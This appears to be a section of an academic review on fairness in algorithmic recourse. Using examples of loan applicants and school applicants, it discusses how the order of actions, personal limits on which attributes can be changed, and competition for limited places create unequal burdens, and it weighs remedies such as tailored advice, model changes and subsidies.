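In Kanamori and colleagues' loan dataset, one extra point of skill raises income by 6. Suppose a lender refuses two applicants with identical profiles and advises both to raise their skill by 1 and their income by 6. Ana can take time off to train, and her income then rises as a result. Beth supports a family and cannot stop earning, so she has to raise her income first, perhaps by working nights, before she can afford to train. The ordering cost, which counts only what each step leaves to do, gives:

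- Ana (skill, then income): *s*<sub>skill</sub>
- Beth (income, then skill): 6*s*<sub>income</sub> + *s*<sub>skill</sub>

If raising income by 6 takes as much effort as raising skill by 1, Beth has to do twice as much as Ana.

A distance measure assigns both women the same burden, because their profiles are the same distance from acceptance. The causal measure does too, since it recommends training to both and treats the higher income as a result of training that takes no extra effort. An analyst could remove training from Beth's permitted actions, but that would also be wrong, because she can train later.

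Such differences can add up to a large gap between groups. Suppose that training first takes 1 unit of effort and the other order takes 2, and that 80% of one group can train first but only 40% of another can. The average effort is then 1.2 units in the first group and 1.6 in the second. With a budget of 1.5 units per person, 80% of the first group can succeed but only 40% of the second. A measure based on end points would show no difference between the groups.

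The fairness formulas would still work if *r*(*x*) measured the effort of the easiest sequence a particular person can carry out. Getting the information to calculate that effort is harder. A loan application does not normally show whether someone could manage three months without pay, and a lender that asks runs into the privacy problem Barocas and colleagues described.

The calculation for Beth assumes that her income stays at its target once she reaches it. If her new skill raises her pay further, she gets some return on the extra effort, but only after she has done the work the lender required.

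### Limits on what each person can change

*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* examines what happens when people differ in which attributes they can change. A hard limit rules out changing an attribute, as when someone cannot increase their income, while a soft limit only makes the change harder.

The paper suggests three ways for people to state their limits before they receive any advice. They can:

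- sort attributes into those they can and cannot change
- also rank the ones they can change by difficulty
- score each attribute on a scale of difficulty and mark the impossible ones

The method turns a rank or score *s* into a weight on the cost of changing that attribute:

*w* = *w*<sub>min</sub> + (*w*<sub>max</sub> − *w*<sub>min</sub>) × ((*s* − 1)/(*s*<sub>max</sub> − 1))<sup>α</sup>

Here *s*<sub>max</sub> is the highest score the person gave to an attribute they can change. If the weights run from 1 to 7 and someone ranks four attributes, α = 1 gives weights of 1, 3, 5 and 7. With α = 2, the weights are about 1, 1.7, 3.7 and 7, which mainly discourages changes to the hardest attribute.

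#### What happens when people have fewer options

The researchers had no data on real preferences, so they generated limits at random. Their main tests used a simulated loan dataset in which people could change up to four attributes: income, savings, the loan amount and the length of the loan.

The researchers compared an exhaustive search with a neural network. The search used the true causal equations and accepted only plausible results. The network produced advice much faster and was trained to favor plausible results, but it could return others. A result counted as plausible if the new profile was at least as common in the population as the person's present one.

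| Attributes each person can change | Valid advice, exhaustive search | Valid advice, neural network | Plausible results, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

The exhaustive search's success rates are low partly because of this definition of plausibility. Without the requirement, the search found valid advice for 87.6% of people who could change only one attribute, though only a quarter of the results counted as plausible. A profile can be less common than someone's present one and still be attainable, so the 22% probably understates how many people had a workable option.

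The average cost of valid advice rose only slightly as people's options narrowed, but this average leaves out everyone for whom the method found no valid advice. An auditor who compared groups by average cost alone could therefore overlook the people with the tightest limits.

Random hard limits reduced the neural network's success rate from 88.0% to 75.3% on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of real borrowers' records. The researchers had to assume a causal graph for these records and estimate the equations.

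Soft limits caused fewer failures. When people ranked the four attributes in the simulated loan data by difficulty without ruling any out, the exhaustive search still succeeded for 95.9% of them. But depending on the weights, it advised between 39% and 49% of people to change the attribute they had ranked as hardest, compared with 61% when the search ignored the rankings. This advice is useless to anyone who cannot change that attribute at all, so people need a way to mark changes as impossible as well as hard.

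#### Why the position in the causal chain matters

Another test bears directly on causal dependence. In the simulated loan data, income affects savings, and the loan amount affects the length of the loan. The researchers compared people more likely to be able to change the causes (income and loan amount) with people more likely to be able to change the effects (savings and loan length).

When each person could change two attributes, the exhaustive search found valid and plausible advice for 59.7% of the first group and 46.7% of the second. When each could change only one, the figures were 25.9% and 16.6%. Without the plausibility requirement, almost everyone who could change two attributes had valid advice, but its average cost was about a third higher for the second group.

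This is probably because people who can change a cause also benefit from its effects. Two people with the same number of options may therefore face different burdens if one of them can act only at the end of the causal chain.

#### Gaps between groups

The researchers also tested whether personal limits could create gaps between groups that an ordinary audit would not find. They randomly assigned each person in the simulated loan data a race, so race had no effect on their finances or on the lender's decision. Everyone could change two of the four attributes. People with the "privileged" set of limits were more likely to be able to change their income and savings, and the others were more likely to be able to change the amount and length of the loan.

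When 90% of white people and 5% of non-white people had the privileged set, non-white people faced higher costs and less plausible targets. This gap came entirely from the limits on which attributes people could change, so an audit that assumed everyone could change all four would have found no racial gap.

Before any limits were added, women already faced higher costs and less plausible targets than men. The gap grew even when the researchers assigned the two sets of limits at random. It grew more when the top quarter of earners got the privileged set, because men in the data earned more. When the limits depended on race, non-white women were especially badly affected.

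The researchers invented these limits, so the test does not show how large such gaps are among real borrowers. It may also understate the disadvantage, because the cost measure does not count the loss to applicants who are approved for a loan that doesn't meet their needs. Someone who can change only the terms of the loan, for example, may have to ask for less money or repay it sooner.

The limits also stay the same throughout a plan, so, as with *GAM Coach*, Beth cannot specify that she can train only later.

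### People with the least time and money

Beth's problem illustrates a broader concern. *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) argues for recourse on the basis of people's need to plan their lives over months or years. Someone might take a course to get a certificate, use the certificate to get a second job, and save the wages for a holiday in Hawaii. It makes sense to start the course only if they can trust that each step will lead to the next.

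People with little money have less reason for such trust, because a small shock can end the plan. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a 2016 Federal Reserve report in which 46% of US adults could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. They also cite a study of people in New Jersey who had lost their driving licences. Of these, 42% reported losing their jobs, and 45% of that group could not find another.

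#### Changes that compete for the same resources

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also point out that changes may be possible separately but not together. For example, advice to get more education, spend less and make larger debt payments might look feasible item by item but be impossible to follow as a whole.

Their technical suggestion is to restrict the search to combinations of attributes that can occur together. This would rule out some impossible targets, but it would not determine when to make each change.

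Advice from different organisations can also conflict. In another of their examples, a research university and a small teaching college both reject an academic for a job. The university advises the academic to publish more, while the college advises them to stop publishing and gain more teaching experience. Following either piece of advice makes the other harder or impossible to follow. Similarly, someone refused by a bank, a landlord and an insurer could end up with three plans that all need the same savings. Each organisation might audit its own plan and find it feasible.

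#### Would more recourse help those who need it most?

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano raise a serious objection to their own proposal. Disadvantaged people may need recourse most often, yet have the least "time, energy, money, and social connections" to pursue it. A system that puts more responsibility on individuals could then make things worse, and people who did not follow its advice might get the blame.

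They reply that society can reduce poverty and improve recourse at the same time. They add that recourse already exists, but rich and well-connected people have more of it. For example, a wealthy driver can pay a lawyer to get a parking ticket cancelled. The aim is therefore to distribute existing recourse better.

These replies are good reasons not to abandon recourse, but they do not show that better advice would narrow the gap. If a lender gives everyone a clear plan, people like Ana may complete it while people like Beth are still earning the money to begin. The gap between them could grow even if both end up better off.

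To avoid blaming people, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose an upper limit on how burdensome a recommended plan can be. If even the easiest plan exceeds the limit, the lender would show it but say that it is probably too burdensome, instead of recommending it. A lender or regulator could count how often this happens, since a high number would suggest a problem that individuals cannot solve. For this to work for Beth, the lender would have to calculate the burden of the order that she can follow, because the burden of Ana's order might fall below the limit and hide the problem.

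### When places are limited

A slower route is a greater disadvantage when people compete for a fixed number of places. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) describe two students, Anne and Dawn, who apply to a school's gifted programme. Anne's score is just below the cut-off and Dawn's is well below it. Both work hard and improve a lot. Anne gets in at her next attempt, but Dawn reapplies three times without getting in.

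The paper measures the burden on each group in two ways:

- effort-to-recourse: the average total effort of people who were first refused and later accepted
- time-to-recourse: the average number of rounds between their first refusal and their acceptance

It compares the disadvantaged group's effort with the advantaged group's as a ratio, and their times as a difference. A ratio of 1.5 means that successful people in the disadvantaged group needed 50% more effort.

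Bell and colleagues measured these burdens in simulations where a fixed number of people succeed and leave in each round while new applicants join. The cut-off therefore depends on the competition. In a simulation of 20 rounds, the group that started with lower scores put in noticeably more effort per success throughout.

Both measures cover only people who eventually succeed, so someone who tries five times and gives up does not affect either average. Bell and colleagues' findings did not change when they included this wasted effort in further experiments. But an auditor of a real system would also need to know what share of each group ever succeeds.

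#### How a rising cut-off magnifies a delay

A short calculation shows why speed matters so much. Suppose a person is *d* points below the cut-off and improves by *v* points a year, while competition raises the cut-off by *g* points a year. If *v* is greater than *g*, the time they need is

years = *d* ÷ (*v* − *g*)

Two people might both be 8 points below the cut-off. One improves by 4 points a year and the other by 3, perhaps because the second has to earn money before training.

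| Cut-off | Improves by 4 points a year | Improves by 3 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2 years | 2 years and 8 months |
| Rises by 2 points a year | 4 years | 8 years |

The rising cut-off increases the difference from eight months to four years. The slower person also has to gain 24 points instead of 16. Someone who improves by 2 points a year never catches up.

This calculation assumes steady progress. Requirements also changed while people followed advice in the simulations by Ceccon and colleagues (2025) and Avasarala and colleagues (2026). Neither study tested whether people who make the same changes in a slower order are disadvantaged, so the size of this effect is unknown.

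### Changing the advice, the model or people's circumstances

#### Better advice

The easiest remedy for a lender is to ask people about their limits and tailor the advice to them. Beth would then get a plan that starts with income rather than with a course she cannot yet afford. She might also learn about an evening course that lets her keep her job. But if no such course exists, the new plan describes her burden more accurately without reducing it.

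A lender also cannot make recourse fair by giving harder advice to people who have easy options. Gupta and colleagues point out that those people could still take the easier route.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest two further changes that could help people on slow routes. One is to let a relative or an appointed representative pursue recourse for people who cannot easily do so themselves, such as hospital patients. The other is to protect people from changes to the rules, like the promise that Wachter and colleagues proposed. Advice could remain valid until a stated date, or the lender could apply whichever of the old and new rules is more lenient. European criminal law has a similar principle, called *lex mitior*. Beth would gain more from this protection than Ana, because the rules have more time to change before she finishes.

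#### A different model

Gupta and colleagues retrained models with a penalty for differences between groups in the average distance to acceptance. They tested support vector machines, which separate accepted from refused people with a boundary, on four datasets about credit and reoffending. Accuracy fell by no more than 1%. The gap between groups narrowed by 51% to 100% among people in the training data, but by only 0% to 55% among new people.

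They also developed a method for other types of model. It gives less weight in training to refused people who are far from acceptance. The gap among new people fell by between 14% and 100%. In one case it fell by 100% among new people but only 20% in the training data, which suggests that results vary a lot from sample to sample.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues showed that a lender can guarantee equal burdens for people and their twins by basing decisions only on attributes unaffected by sex, race or other protected attributes. In simulations with linear decision rules, this reduced accuracy from 86–90% to 65–67%. Adding the unobserved factors behind the excluded attributes restored the accuracy, but the simulation supplied their true values. A real lender would have to estimate them using assumptions it could not test.

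The guarantee also assumes that the person and the twin can take the same actions with the same effort. As von Kügelgen and colleagues note, this assumption fails if a group faces a legal ban or social pressure against taking a certain job or applying for a certificate. It would also fail if women were more likely than men to need to earn money before training.

Ana and Beth have identical present attributes, so a model that uses only those attributes must treat them the same. A lender could lower the income requirement for everyone, which would shorten Beth's route, but it might then approve more people who cannot repay.

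When places are limited, the organisation could change how it selects people. Bell and colleagues propose a method that rewards effort, based on the view that people should be compared only with others from similar circumstances. The method reduced disparities in their simulations. The organisation would need to know which circumstances to count, and the law may restrict its use of some, such as race or sex.

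#### Outside help

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and help people meet its requirements. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested subsidies in their example of two groups with the same average income. In one version, everyone in the more unequal group whose income was more than 1.5 below the cut-off received 1.5. This changed nobody's decision, but it reduced the average distance to the cut-off among refused people in that group from about 1.6 to 0.9, close to the other group's 0.8. Of the subsidies in that set, this one narrowed the gap most but cost the most.

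A subsidy could help Beth more directly by changing which step she can take first. If a grant replaced her wages during the course, she could train first, as Ana does, and the effort required of her would fall from 6*s*<sub>income</sub> + *s*<sub>skill</sub> to *s*<sub>skill</sub>. Under the example's assumptions, this would remove the whole difference between them, and the grant would have to last only as long as the course.

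Support that helps one group may not help another. In an example from Kavouras and colleagues, a training programme would enable two-thirds of the employees in one racial group to qualify for promotion but none in the other, because the two groups fell short on different measures of performance. Offering everyone the same programme would widen the gap between the groups.

Outside help also gives people a reason to exaggerate their difficulties. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* assumes that people state their limits truthfully, which is reasonable when a false answer would only bring them worse advice. The paper warns that people may be less truthful once money depends on the answer. Someone would then have to check claims such as Beth's, which takes time and requires more personal information.

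Advice and grants can make competition for a fixed number of places fairer, but only adding places would let more applicants succeed. If a grant helps Beth get a place, someone else goes without, possibly a person with the same difficulties who did not receive a grant.
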